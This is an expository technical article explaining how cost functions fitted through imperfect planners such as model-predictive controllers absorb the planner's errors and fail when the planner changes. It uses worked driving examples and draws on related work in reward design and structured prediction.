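# Learned cost functions that absorb a planner's errors and fail when the planner changes

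## How a cost is fitted through a planner

Many robots and self-driving cars choose their movements with a planner, a program that compares possible sequences of actions, gives each a numerical cost, and returns the lowest-cost sequence it can find. The cost represents what the designers want the machine to avoid, such as collisions, delay or jerky steering. A cost function is hard to write by hand, so engineers often fit it to examples of good behaviour. They run the planner with a candidate cost function, compare the result with what a skilled person did, and adjust the function until the two agree. No practical planner finds the best plan every time, so the fitted cost function may reflect the planner's errors as well as the person's aims. The machine may then behave worse if the same cost function is used with a different planner, even a better one.

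### Costs, plans and rollouts

Suppose a car comes up behind a slower car while the next lane is free. The *state* x holds the positions, speeds and headings of both cars. The *actions* u are steering and acceleration, and after each short time step the state becomes x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). A *cost function* C(x, u; θ) assigns a number to each state and action, with lower numbers for better driving. It is often a weighted sum of a few measurable features, with the parameters θ as the weights. *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021) uses such a sum for a simulated car, with features such as the squared gap between actual and target speed, a sharp penalty near another car, and the distance from the centre of the lane. The cost of a whole drive is the sum of C over all T time steps.

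Suppose each step behind the slower car has a cost of 1 and each step straddling the lane line has a cost of 3. A lane change takes three steps, after which the car drives at its target speed and incurs no further cost. Over a 15-step task, staying behind the slower car has a total cost of 15 and changing lanes has a total cost of 9, so the car should change lanes.

A *planner* is any procedure that takes a cost and a starting state and returns actions. Its *planning horizon* K is the number of future steps whose cost it counts. K is usually much smaller than T, because the computation has to finish before the car needs its next command. With K = 5, staying costs 5 and changing lanes still costs 9, so the lowest-cost plan is now to stay. Adding a *terminal cost* V, a cost on the last planned state that stands in for everything after the horizon, can correct this. In the example, V should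 be 10 if the car is still behind the slower one after five steps, because ten slow steps remain, and 0 if the road ahead is clear. Staying then costs 15 again, and changing lanes has the lower cost. Outside toy examples, designers have to estimate V, and the estimate is rarely exact.

Most of the planners that matter here use *model-predictive control* (MPC). The controller measures the current state, plans K steps ahead, executes only the first action, then measures and plans again. At each step it looks for the actions that minimise

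Σ C(x̂(k), u(k); θ) + V(x̂(K)), summed over k = 0, …, K−1, with x̂(k+1) = f̂(x̂(k), u(k)).

The hats mark predictions. The planner's internal model of how the car and the traffic move is f̂, which may differ from the real f. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026) date the method to the chemical industry of the 1970s, where processes were slow enough to allow ample time to solve each problem. Robots now solve such problems tens or hundreds of times a second.

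The *rollout* is the trajectory that the car actually executes. It consists of the first action from each successive plan, so it may not resemble any single plan. For example, if every plan starts the lane change two steps in the future, the car never changes lanes.

### Inferring a cost from behaviour

Inferring a cost from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, or inverse optimal control. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that scores well on a given reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour, the *demonstrations*, and finds a reward that the *demonstrator* could have been maximising. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares it with work in economics that infers people's preferences from their choices over time. Both fields assume that the people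 they observe choose rationally, and both want results that apply in new situations. Economists want to predict how people will respond to an untried tax. Roboticists want more than a copy of the expert's moves. Gammelli and colleagues contrast a robot that has learned to turn right at a particular junction with one that has learned to prefer fast roads with few stop signs. The first robot has learned nothing it can use at a junction the expert never visited. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved route quality by 16–24%. The oldest difficulty with inverse reinforcement learning is that the answer is not unique. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good and therefore fits any demonstration, and many less trivial rewards can fit equally well.

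### The fitting loop

The *true cost* is the cost that the engineer assumes the demonstrator is minimising. In a simulation it is a known formula, which the experimenter can use for scoring, but for a human driver it is a hypothesis. The *fitted cost* is the output of the following loop.

1. Propose parameters θ. A guess will do, or equal weights on all the features.
2. Run the planner P on the cost with those parameters, from the state x in which the demonstration began. The output is a plan P(θ, x).
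3. Compare the plan with the demonstrated trajectory ξ. A common measure is the squared distance L(θ) = ‖P(θ, x) − ξ‖², added up over all the demonstrations.
4. Change θ so as to make L smaller, and go back to step 2 until L stops falling.

*A Gauss-Newton-Induced Structure-Exploiting Algorithm for Differentiable Optimal Control* (2025) applies the loop in essentially this form to a car that imitates a human driver.

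In the overtaking example, let w be the cost of each step behind the slower car, which the engineer does not know, and keep the lane-line cost at its known value of 3. The demonstrator's true w is 1, and the demonstrator changes lanes. Suppose for now that the planner counts all 15 steps and always finds the lowest-cost plan. If the engineer starts from w = 0.3, staying costs 4.5 and changing lanes costs 9. The planner therefore stays behind the slower car, unlike the demonstrator, so the engineer raises w. Once w passes 0.6, the planner changes lanes, L drops to zero and the loop stops. Any w above 0.6 fits this demonstration, including 0.7 and 50 as well as the true value of 1. A second demonstration can narrow the range. If the same driver stays behind a slow car that is about to turn off after eight steps, then 8w must be less than 9, so w is below 1.125.

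The comparison in step 3 can use either the plan or the rollout, but a good match on the plan does not guarantee a good rollout. In one example, *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) fits two weights of a motor controller by matching the planned output to demonstrations, then checks the weights in a 36-step rollout during which an unannounced load hits the motor.

In step 4, the engineer needs to know which way to move each weight. Trying many values and keeping the best can work when there are few weights. With more, engineers usually compute a gradient by the chain rule, ∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂P)(∂P/∂θ). The factor ∂L/∂P is the change in the mismatch when the plan shifts slightly, and it follows directly from the formula for L. The factor ∂P/∂θ is the shift in the plan when the weights change, and computing it requires differentiating through the planner. A finished plan satisfies a set of equations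 stating that no small permitted adjustment of the actions would lower the cost further. If θ moves a little, the plan must also move to keep satisfying them, and solving for that movement gives ∂P/∂θ. *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* (2026) states that the matrix of derivatives of those equations must be invertible for this to work, in which case the plan varies smoothly with θ nearby. A bare choice between two manoeuvres gives no useful gradient, since the plan stays the same between w = 0.3 and w = 0.5 and then jumps at 0.6. Real plans, however, consist of speeds and steering angles, which often shift a little when a weight does.

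The practice in its current form goes back to *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018). *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to human driving recorded in city traffic. More recently, *TurboMPC* (2026) recovered 18 cost weights for a humanoid robot from demonstrations of standing balance. The demonstrations came from an MPC controller with the same simplified dynamics as the controller being trained, which makes the weights easier to recover. Human drivers do not plan with the engineer's software, and their true weights are not available to check the fitted ones against.

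### Four approximations in a practical planner

In practice, step 2 falls short of the best possible behaviour under the candidate cost, which it would return in theory. Jain and colleagues trace MPC's shortfall to four simplifications.

One is the short horizon, which in the overtaking example keeps the car behind the slower one, although changing lanes would be better for the full task. Gammelli and colleagues describe a more dangerous version. A car drives towards an obstacle at high speed, and its controller's horizon is so short that it starts braking only when the car can no longer stop in time.

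A planner can also err because its optimisation is limited and local. It starts from a rough plan and improves it by small adjustments for a fixed number of rounds. In most of their tests, Jain and colleagues ran 100 steps of gradient descent from each of three starting plans (straight on, steer left, steer right) and kept the lowest-cost result. If a third car is right alongside in the free lane, the best plan may be to slow down a good deal, let that car pass and then pull out. Small adjustments will not reach that plan if slowing down slightly raises the cost and only slowing down a lot lowers it.

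The internal model is also inexact. It may leave out a crosswind or mispredict when the other driver will brake. Replanning from a newly measured state corrects part of the resulting drift, but an error that is always in the same direction can build up over the rollout.

The last simplification is that MPC computes each plan as though the car will carry out all K steps, when it will carry out only one and then plan again. The plan therefore doesn't account for later revisions, which matters when new information is about to arrive. Suppose the slower car straddles the lane line and may settle in either lane. A single fixed plan has to commit to a lane now, with an even chance that it will be blocked, so the plan with the lowest cost is to slow down. A planner that accounted for replanning would hold its speed until one lane came free.

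More computing time lets a planner look further ahead and search more thoroughly, but it does not by itself correct a wrong model or make an ordinary MPC plan account for the replanning that will follow.

### New planner, new task, new environment

People who fit a cost usually intend to reuse it under other conditions, and it matters which conditions change. A *planner change* alters the procedure that turns the cost into actions, such as the algorithm, the horizon, the number of optimisation steps, the starting plan or the internal model, but leaves the task and the real road the same. The *training planner* is the one inside the fitting loop, and the *test planner* is the one that later uses the fitted cost. A new task instance keeps the planner and the world but changes the start or the goal; for example, the car may start at a higher speed or have to reach a different exit. An environment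 change alters the real dynamics f, for example when the wind strengthens or the same software is used in a heavier car.

Success under one kind of change is weak evidence of success under others. Two experiments by Jain and colleagues changed the starting state or the environment, but not the planner. In the first, they tested costs tuned for their simulated car on 24 new starting states. In the second, they added a crosswind to the simulator but not to the planner's model. They then searched for a new cost in the windy simulator, so they did not test whether an earlier cost still worked there.

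The planner's model error is the gap between the true dynamics f and the planner's internal model f̂, so it depends on both the environment and the planner. Wind widens the gap without any change to the planner, and an engineer can then narrow it by adding the wind to f̂, which does change the planner.

The usual argument for learning a cost instead of copying actions is that a cost can carry over to new places and new robots. Gammelli and colleagues point to junctions that the expert never visited, and to robots whose bodies or dynamics differ from the expert's. A cost fitted through one planner could work in both cases with that planner and still fail with a new one.

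When the loop stops, the engineer knows that a particular planner reproduces the demonstrations when run on a particular cost. In the overtaking example, the planner was perfect, and the two demonstrations confined w to a range from 0.6 to 1.125, which contains the true value. With the five-step planner in the same loop, the engineer will again search for a weight at which the plan changes lanes. Finding one would show that the five-step planner matches the demonstrations at that weight, but not that the weight is close to the true value.

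## Why the fit puts the planner's error into the cost

With the five-step planner, staying behind the slower car costs 5w and changing lanes still costs 9, so the plan changes lanes only when w is above 1.8. An engineer who fits the lane-change demonstration through this planner will therefore get a weight above 1.8, although the driver's true weight is 1. The planner counts only five of the fifteen slow steps, so it can match the demonstration only if each of those five costs more than it costs the driver.

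### The general argument

Let P*(θ, x) be the output of an exact planner, one that always returns the lowest-cost behaviour for the whole task. The practical planner's output is then

P(θ, x) = P*(θ, x) + e(θ, x),

where e is the planner's error. Suppose that the demonstrator acts optimally under the true parameters θ*, so that ξ = P*(θ*, x). (Real demonstrators have limits of their own, which complicate any reading of their preferences.) The mismatch at the true parameters is

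L(θ*) = ‖P(θ*, x) − ξ‖² = ‖e(θ*, x)‖².

The true parameters therefore have a training error above zero whenever the planner errs on the demonstration. Some other θ may do better. Let J = ∂P/∂θ be the shift in the practical planner's output for a small change in the parameters, measured at θ*. The gradient of L at θ* is 2Jᵀe. It is zero only if the planner makes no error or if no small change of θ can shift the plan along the direction of the error. In every other case L falls as θ moves away from θ*, and the loop follows it down. If J is invertible and the plan responds to θ roughly in proportion, the loop stops near

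θ̂ ≈ θ* − J⁻¹e.

The term −J⁻¹e is the *compensation*, the part of the fitted cost that offsets the planner's error. The planner still errs at θ̂, but the altered cost shifts the plan by an equal amount in the opposite direction.

An exact planner does not make the practical planner's error, but θ̂ still compensates for it. The exact planner's output therefore misses the demonstration by about −J*J⁻¹e, where J* = ∂P*/∂θ. This miss is larger than the original error if the exact planner responds more strongly to θ than the practical one does, which is common when the practical planner errs by stopping early. More demonstrations do not help if the practical planner errs in the same way on all of them.

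### A planner that stops after ten steps

A one-number problem shows all of this exactly. The action is a single number u, the cost is ½(u − θ)², and the demonstrator chooses u = 1, so the true θ is 1. The planner starts from u = 0 and takes gradient steps of size 0.1. The gradient is u − θ, so each step is

u ← u − 0.1(u − θ),

which closes a tenth of the remaining gap between u and θ. After k steps, a fraction 0.9ᵏ of the gap is left and the planner returns θ(1 − 0.9ᵏ). With ten steps that is 0.651θ.

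At the true θ the planner returns 0.651, which is 0.349 short of the demonstration. The loop raises θ until 0.651θ equals 1, at θ = 1.535, where the training error is zero. The general formula gives the same answer, since J is 0.651 and e is −0.349, so the compensation is 0.349/0.651 = 0.535. The table gives the output of four planners under each cost, and the right answer is 1 in every case.

| Planner | Output with the true cost (θ = 1) | Output with the fitted cost (θ = 1.535) |
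|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.410 | 0.629 |
| 10 steps | 0.651 | 1.000 |
| 20 steps | 0.878 | 1.349 |
| Exact | 1.000 | 1.535 |

More computation always brings the output closer to 1 under the true cost, but under the fitted cost, computation beyond ten steps moves it further from 1. The 20-step planner overshoots by 0.349, exactly as far as the ten-step planner fell short under the true cost, and the exact planner overshoots by 0.535.

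The fitted cost can still be the better choice after the planner changes. The five-step planner returns 0.629 with the fitted cost and only 0.410 with the true one, because it errs in the same direction as the training planner and so benefits from part of the compensation. The fitted cost is better for any planner with up to 14 steps, and the true cost is better from 15 steps on.

The step size and starting point matter as well as the number of steps. If the step size is 0.2 instead of 0.1, ten steps on the fitted cost return 1.370. If the planner starts from the right answer, u = 1, ten steps move it to 1.349. Amos and Yarats (2019), in *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method*, describe learning through a fixed number of gradient steps as liable to over-fit to the optimiser's settings.

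### Why held-out tests miss the problem

Suppose the demonstrator must reach a goal g and chooses u = g. The same calculation gives a fitted θ of 1.535g for any g, so an engineer can write the cost as ½(u − wg)², with one weight w for all goals. The true w is 1, but fitting to any single demonstration gives w = 1.535. With this fitted weight, the ten-step planner returns exactly g for every goal, so tests on held-out goals show zero error. If g is a stopping point 20 metres ahead, an exact planner with the same weight will aim for a point 30.7 metres ahead.

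Held-out tests can catch a fit that has memorised its examples, but they cannot detect a planner error absorbed into the cost if they run the training planner. They measure the learned cost and that planner together, and this combination generalises perfectly, so it gets the same score as the true cost with an exact planner would.

The tests cannot detect the planner's error at all here because the planner falls short by the same fraction of every goal, and one weight can correct a constant fraction. A shortfall that varied from case to case would leave some mismatch. Suppose the planner starts from 0 in half the demonstrations and from the goal in the other half. It needs w = 1.535 in the first half and w = 1 in the second. The fitted weight is 1.268, and every plan misses its goal by about 17%. The engineer would notice the miss but could not tell from its size alone whether the planner,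 the cost or the demonstrator was at fault.

The same effect appears in experiments on *neural ordinary differential equations*. In these models a neural network gives the rate at which a state changes, and a numerical solver turns the rates into a trajectory by taking many small steps. The solver corresponds to the planner, and larger steps make it less accurate. Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, trained such models to classify two artificial data sets and two standard sets of images, using solvers with a range of step sizes. Classification accuracy showed no clear dependence on step size when each model was tested with the solver used to train it. Accuracy fell sharply when models trained with large steps were given a more accurate solver. For models trained with steps below a critical size, which differed between data sets, a more accurate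 solver made no clear difference. The researchers did not retune the learning rate for each step size, which could hide a weak trend in the same-solver results. This does not affect the evidence for the sharp drop, which comes from testing the same trained model with two solvers.

*On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a network, when trained on data from a true differential equation, approximates a modified equation. The largest correction in the modified equation is the solver's leading error with the sign reversed, much like the term −J⁻¹e above. For a solver of order p and step size h, the distance between the learned and the true equation is at most a multiple of hᵖ plus a term for imperfect training. On a simulated pendulum, the measured exponents were 1.01 for a first-order solver and 1.97 for a second-order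 one, close to the predicted 1 and 2. The theorem assumes smooth equations and a short enough time span. It also concerns a solver that simulates one trajectory without choosing between manoeuvres, so it applies better to planners that stop early than to planners that miss the best manoeuvre.

### When compensation is small or absent

Compensation shrinks as the planner becomes exact. In the one-number problem, the fitted θ for a k-step planner is 1/(1 − 0.9ᵏ), which is 2.44 for five steps, 1.14 for 20 and 1.005 for 50. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018) gives a more general result for problems where one optimisation runs inside another, as the planner runs inside the fitting loop. If the inner problem has a single best solution for every setting of the outer parameters, then under some regularity conditions the answers from T inner steps converge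 to the exact answers as T grows. If the inner problem doesn't always have a single best solution, the function that the T-step procedure minimises may be unrelated to the intended one, according to *Far-HO* (2018), a companion paper on software for such problems. Driving often fails this condition, since passing on the left and passing on the right can both be local minima. Even with an exact planner, which removes the compensation, the fitted cost is still not unique.

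A cost may also be too rigid to compensate for the planner's error. In the overtaking example, the five-step planner counts five slow steps whether or not the slow car is about to turn off, so it needs w above 1.8 to match the lane change and below 1.8 to match the decision to stay. No single weight does both, so more fitting will not remove the mismatch. Adding a feature that distinguishes the two situations, such as the other car's indicator, would let the cost fit both demonstrations again, but the engineer would lose the mismatch as a sign of the planner's error.

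A flexible enough cost can in principle cancel any planner error. Jain and colleagues point out that there is always a cost that makes an MPC planner recover the best possible actions, provided that its local optimisation converges. One such cost is the squared distance between the planner's actions and the best ones. This example shows that such a cost exists, but it is useless in practice because it requires knowing the best actions in advance. A neural network with many inputs comes closer to this degree of flexibility than a sum of five features does.

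The planner already reproduces some demonstrations with the true cost, so the learned cost doesn't have to compensate for planner error on them. For example, the five-step planner with w = 1 correctly stays behind the car that is about to turn off. If all the demonstrations were like that one, every weight below 1.8, including the true value of 1, would fit them perfectly. The loop would stay at w = 1 if it started there, but the demonstrations wouldn't steer it there from a different starting weight.

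### The same effect in structured prediction

Researchers in *structured prediction* met this problem before people began differentiating through motion planners. Structured prediction means choosing many linked labels at once, such as a label for every pixel of an image. The model's parameters determine a score for each complete labelling, and an *inference* procedure uses the scores to make a prediction, as a planner uses a cost to choose actions. Exact inference is usually too slow, so people use an approximation for both training and prediction.

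Wainwright (2006), in *Estimating the "Wrong" Graphical Model*, studied a two-stage task of this kind, in which a statistician estimates a model from clean samples and then uses it to restore a new, noisy sample. The model is a *Markov random field*, a network of variables in which each variable depends directly on its neighbours. Both stages need the *marginals*, the probabilities of each variable's possible values, but calculating them exactly generally takes too long in a network with loops. In both stages, Wainwright instead used the same *convex relaxation*, an easier optimisation problem with a single solution.

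He proved that the estimated parameters θ̂ generally differ from the true θ* even with unlimited data. The estimate settles where

τ(θ̂) = μ(θ*),

with μ for the exact marginals and τ for the approximate ones. This is the condition P(θ̂, x) = ξ in another setting. Suppose now that noise has drowned the new sample completely, so that the best restoration depends on the model alone. The wrong parameters, put through the approximation, give exactly the right marginals. The true parameters, put through the same approximation, generally do not.

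As the new sample becomes clearer, it moves the calculation away from the point where the errors cancel. Wainwright's main theorem bounds the resulting extra squared error, compared with the best possible restoration. The bound falls to zero when the sample is pure noise. It also falls to zero when the sample is noise-free, because a clean sample makes the model almost irrelevant. In a simulated grid of 64 variables, the wrong parameters gave smaller errors than the true ones up to a signal level of about 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the true parameters did slightly better above that level.

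Wainwright counts the compensation as a benefit because he scores only the error of the final restoration, limits computation in both stages, and uses the parameters for nothing else. Much the same applies to a learned cost that will only ever run in the planner it was trained with, so an engineer would gain nothing by replacing it with the true cost. The argument no longer holds if the second stage uses an exact method instead, because the best possible restoration then uses θ*.

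Even when learning and prediction use the same approximation, whether their errors cancel depends on the queries the model must answer. *Query Training* (2020) notes that Wainwright's estimate gives the right marginals when there is no new evidence, and argues that training should account for the queries the model will face later. Using the same approximation can still help. *Prediction-Centric Learning of Independent Cascade Dynamics from Partial Observations* (2020) reports that using one approximate method for both learning and prediction produced a model with much stronger predictive power, whereas perfectly recovered parameters may predict badly when the prediction method is approximate.

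Kulesza and Pereira (2007), in *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference*, showed that learning through an approximation can also fail outright. In one example, the model is too rigid to compensate for the approximation's error. Three nodes form a triangle, with labels restricted so that only one pair can agree at a time. Each pair has a score for agreeing, and the right answer is to match the pair with the largest input. For inputs of 4, 3 and 3, exact inference with all weights equal to 1 matches the first pair and scores 4. The approximation, a *linear-programming relaxation*, also permits half-and-half labels. If every node takes half of each of its labels, every pair half-agrees, and the total is (4 + 3 + 3)/2 = 5. This is higher than 4, so the relaxation returns an answer that favours no pair.

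Changing the weights does not help. The training data also contain the inputs (3, 4, 3) and (3, 3, 4), so each pair must outscore the other pairs when its own input is 4. That requires every weight to be more than three quarters of every other, and the half-and-half answer then always scores higher than the correct one. The relaxation's score on this network is guaranteed to be at most 1.5 times the true maximum, but this limit on the score's error does not ensure that some choice of weights will produce the right labels.

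Their other example has weights that work, but they are the reverse of the correct ones. Four linked nodes must all take the label +1 or all take −1, and two training examples require

w₁ + 0.95w₂ < 0 and 0.95w₁ + w₂ > 0.

The weights (−1, 1) satisfy both conditions under exact inference. An approximate method called *loopy belief propagation* gives two of the nodes about 9% too much influence, which turns each 0.95 into 1.035. With these values, (1, −1) satisfies both conditions and (−1, 1) satisfies neither. Someone who fitted the weights using the approximation and then switched to exact inference would get both examples wrong, and would also be wrong about the sign of both weights. Kulesza and Pereira built the example to make a point, so it can't be used to estimate how often reversals happen. It does show that when the demonstrations depend on a close decision, the weights can have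 to change a lot to compensate for a small planner error.

The *perceptron*, a standard learning rule, also fails on this example. It corrects the weights after each mistake on the assumption that inference is exact. Each pass through the two training examples moves the weights further from the pair that works, so learning never converges. The fitting loop can fail in a similar way. If the engineer computes ∂P/∂θ from the equations that a finished plan satisfies, but the planner stops before satisfying them, the derivative describes a different planner from the one in the loop.

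More usefully, the fit sometimes moves the cost to a region where the approximation makes no error. In *Train and Test Tightness of LP Relaxations in Structured Prediction*, Meshi, Mahdavi and colleagues (2015) studied why linear-programming relaxations so often return whole labels rather than fractional ones, in which case the answer is also the exact optimum. They showed that training through the relaxation minimises an upper bound on the gap between the relaxed and the exact best score. They cite earlier results on parsing sentences, where the relaxation returned whole labels in 92.88% of cases after training through the relaxation and in 83.47% after exact training. In a task of assigning several labels to each item, the figures were 99.57% and 17.7%. Wherever the relaxation returns whole labels, switching to an exact solver leaves the score unchanged. The labels may still be wrong, since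 Meshi and colleagues found that the relaxed and exact solutions agreed just as often after training on random labels.

Something similar can happen in the one-number problem if the cost is ½a(u − θ)² and the loop fits a as well as θ. The exact planner's answer does not depend on a, but each gradient step now closes a fraction 0.1a of the gap between u and θ. With a = 10 and θ = 1, the planner reaches 1 in a single step and stays there, so any number of steps gives the right answer, as does an exact planner. With a = 1 and θ = 1.535, only the ten-step planner is right. Both fits have zero training error, and so do all the combinations in between, such as a = 2 with θ = 1.120. A loop that starts from a = 1 and θ = 1 and follows the gradient in small steps will raise both parameters together, because raising either one brings the plan closer to the demonstration. It will stop at a cost on which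 the planner converges somewhat faster, but with θ still above its true value.

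## Costs designed on purpose to offset a planner's defects

The fitting loop adds compensation to a cost as a side effect, but an engineer who knows the true cost can add it deliberately by giving the planner a *surrogate cost*, a cost altered so that a limited planner does better on the true one. In the overtaking example, each step behind the slower car has a true weight of 1, and the five-step planner never overtakes. If the engineer raises the weight to 2, staying behind for five steps has a surrogate cost of 10, while changing lanes has a surrogate cost of 9. The car then overtakes, which lowers the true cost of the whole drive from 15 to 9.

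When the slower car will turn off after eight steps, the higher weight also makes the planner overtake, at a true cost of 9, although waiting would have cost 8. The two drives together have a true cost of 18 with the surrogate weight and 23 with the true weight, so the surrogate is still better for this planner. A planner that counts all 15 steps does better with the true weight, making the right decision in both drives for a total of 17. With the surrogate weight of 2, it overtakes in both, for a total of 18.

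### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave a general definition of the best surrogate. They worked with rewards instead of costs and took their terms from evolution. An *agent* is a program that acts in an environment and learns from the results, and a reward function r steers its learning. A separate *fitness function* F scores the agent's whole history h. The *optimal reward* is

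r* = argmax E[F(h)], over all r in a set R,

where the expectation E covers the environments that the agent may meet. F corresponds to the true cost with its sign reversed, and r* to the best surrogate. The history depends on the agent as well as on the reward. A reward that is optimal for one agent may therefore be a poor one for another agent, even with the same fitness function and the same environments.

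In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated creature lives for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stops its hunger for one step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but the creature cannot eat while thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again about ten steps after a drink on average. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a fixed value to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalized thirst, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. When the penalty was too large, the creature drank so much that it ate too rarely.

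The creature used *Q-learning*, which estimates the long-run reward of each action from experience. With unlimited experience, Q-learning finds the best behaviour for any reward, including one given only for food. The thirst penalty therefore probably helps by speeding up learning within a limited lifetime.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how far ahead an agent could plan. The agent is a simulated bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors and plans d moves ahead. Planning eight moves ahead is always enough to reach a worm, but with a smaller d there is often no worm within range. The true reward comes only from eating, so all moves then have the same value and the bird wanders at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for any action the bird had not recently taken in its current square, which makes its search systematic.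 They looked for the best weights on eating and on the bonus separately for each d from 0 to 9.

The designed reward helped a great deal at planning depths between d = 0 and d = 8. At some of these depths, the bird did at least as well as one that planned two moves further with the true reward. The designed reward made no difference at d = 0, where the bird does not plan at all, or from d = 8 upwards, where the true reward already gives the best behaviour.

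The experiment searched for a new reward at each planning depth, so it does not show how a deep planner would behave with a shallow planner's reward. There is a hint in a second experiment, where the bird planned without a depth limit but could not see a worm until it reached the worm's square. The best reward had a weight of 0.989 on the bonus and 0.147 on eating. With that reward the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step, compared with 0.006 for random movement and almost none with the true reward. A bird that kept track of the squares it had already searched ate 0.1153 per step. With the designed reward, that bird would have got nearly all its reward from doing things it had not done recently, and very little from worms. The researchers did not test this, so whether it would have eaten fewer worms is unknown.

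### Surrogate costs for a simulated car

Jain and colleagues brought the idea to MPC and to continuous steering and acceleration. Their search has two levels. The inner level is the planner, which at every step minimises a candidate cost with parameters θ′ over a horizon of K = 5. The outer level runs this planner for a whole drive and scores the rollout by the true cost, with parameters θ. The search therefore looks for the θ′ that minimises the average over starting states of

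Σ C(x(t), u(t); θ), summed over t = 0, …, T−1,

where u(t) is the first action of the plan that the inner level makes from x(t) with the candidate cost. The true horizon T is 15 or 20 steps, three or four times as long as the planner's.

The outer level treats the planner as a black box. An evolutionary search proposes a batch of weights, simulates drives with each, and concentrates later proposals around the best ones. It stopped after 85 candidates. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) instead improve the reward by gradient steps while the agent is running.

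Jain and colleagues also scaled every set of weights to the same overall length. The search can therefore only change the weights relative to one another, and cannot lengthen the planner's gradient steps by multiplying all the weights by the same factor.

Each of the three drives tested was built around one defect of the planner. The table shows how much each drive reduced the true cost, compared with running the same planner on the true cost.

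| Defect | Situation | T | Reduction in true cost | How the surrogate differs from the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | A slower car is ahead in the same lane | 15 | 86% | Penalises staying in the centre of the lane |
| Local optimisation | Another car blocks a move to the right lane | 15 | 24% | Smaller collision penalty, higher cost for being far from the right lane |
| No allowance for replanning | A slow car straddles two lanes and will choose one | 20 | 49% | Smaller lane-line penalty, larger penalty for missing the target speed |

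For these figures, the search and the scoring used the same single starting state. The figures therefore measure how much compensation a search can find for one drive, and are an upper estimate of what a surrogate would achieve on drives it was not tuned for.

In the first drive, the true cost is the same in each lane, but the surrogate's penalty for the lane centre makes the car move out at once. The penalty depends on the car's position in the lane, not on the traffic, so even on an empty road it would push a planner with a long horizon away from the lane centre.

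The surrogate for the second drive is more worrying because it lowers the penalty for collisions. The planner had only one starting plan instead of the usual three, and with the true cost it got stuck in the left lane. With the surrogate, small adjustments were enough to reach the better plan of letting the other car pass first. A planner with a wider search could find that plan using the true cost, but with the surrogate it might pass closer to the other car than the true cost would justify.

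In the third drive, the surrogate makes the car hold its speed behind the straddling car and take whichever lane comes free. A planner that accounted for its own replanning would not need the surrogate, and the smaller lane-line penalty would only make that planner more willing to drive between lanes.

Jain and colleagues tested the surrogates on new starting states but not with a better planner, so these consequences for better planners are inferred from the surrogates' weights. In the first two drives, a surrogate tuned on one starting state also lowered the true cost on the new ones. In the third, surrogates often did worse than the true cost when tuned on fewer than five starting states, but consistently did better when tuned on more than five.

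A terminal cost is the more usual remedy for a short horizon. In the first drive, adding a learned terminal cost to the true cost reduced the rollout's true cost by 60%, and adding the surrogate as well brought the reduction to 80%. Jain and colleagues conclude that the two methods are complementary. The surrogate did improve on the terminal cost alone, but if all the percentages have the same baseline, the surrogate worked better without the terminal cost, reducing the true cost by 86%. Both methods add an incentive to overtake, so together they may overcorrect.

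There is a general reason why a surrogate can do more than a terminal cost. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, showed that in many planning agents a designed reward can reproduce the effect of any terminal reward, but not the other way round. To see why, write the terminal cost as a sum of changes:

V(x̂(K)) = V(x̂(0)) + Σ [V(x̂(k+1)) − V(x̂(k))].

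Adding the change in V to the cost of each step gives the same plan as adding V at the end, because the two totals differ only by V(x̂(0)), the value of the starting state, which the planner cannot change. This argument requires a step cost that can take any form, so a surrogate made only of a few driving features may be unable to copy a given terminal cost. Unlike a step cost, a terminal cost cannot change the order of two plans that end in the same state, however different their routes.

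The crosswind test addressed the fourth defect, the inexact model. The new surrogates again beat the true cost in all three drives, and the car did about as well as it had without wind. It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from correcting for the wind, because the planner still had a short horizon, a local search and no allowance for replanning, and the surrogates could have gained as much from correcting those defects as they had before. A test with a planner whose only defect was the missing wind would have separated the two effects.

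### Offsetting a wrong model

A simple example isolates the effect of a wrong model. A vehicle at position x = 0 must stop at position 1 after one step. In the planner's model, an action u moves the vehicle to x + u, but a steady drift actually carries it to x + u + 0.2. The planner minimises the squared distance between the predicted position and a target r. With r at its true value of 1, the planner chooses u = 1 and the vehicle stops at 1.2. A search over r will settle on 0.8, a compensation of −0.2, because the planner then chooses u = 0.8 and the vehicle stops at 1.

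Suppose an engineer measures the drift and adds it to the model, but keeps the tuned target. The planner then chooses u = 0.6 to reach a predicted position of 0.8, and the vehicle stops at 0.8. The table gives the stopping position in all four cases.

| Target | Model without drift | Model with drift |
|---|---|---|
| True target, r = 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Tuned target, r = 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Either correction works alone, but using both makes the vehicle miss by as much as it originally did, in the opposite direction. Replanning does not help, because the same drift follows every new plan and the vehicle settles at the same wrong position. A change in the environment can have the same effect as the engineer's improvement. If the drift stops and the planner stays the same, the tuned target again brings the vehicle to 0.8.

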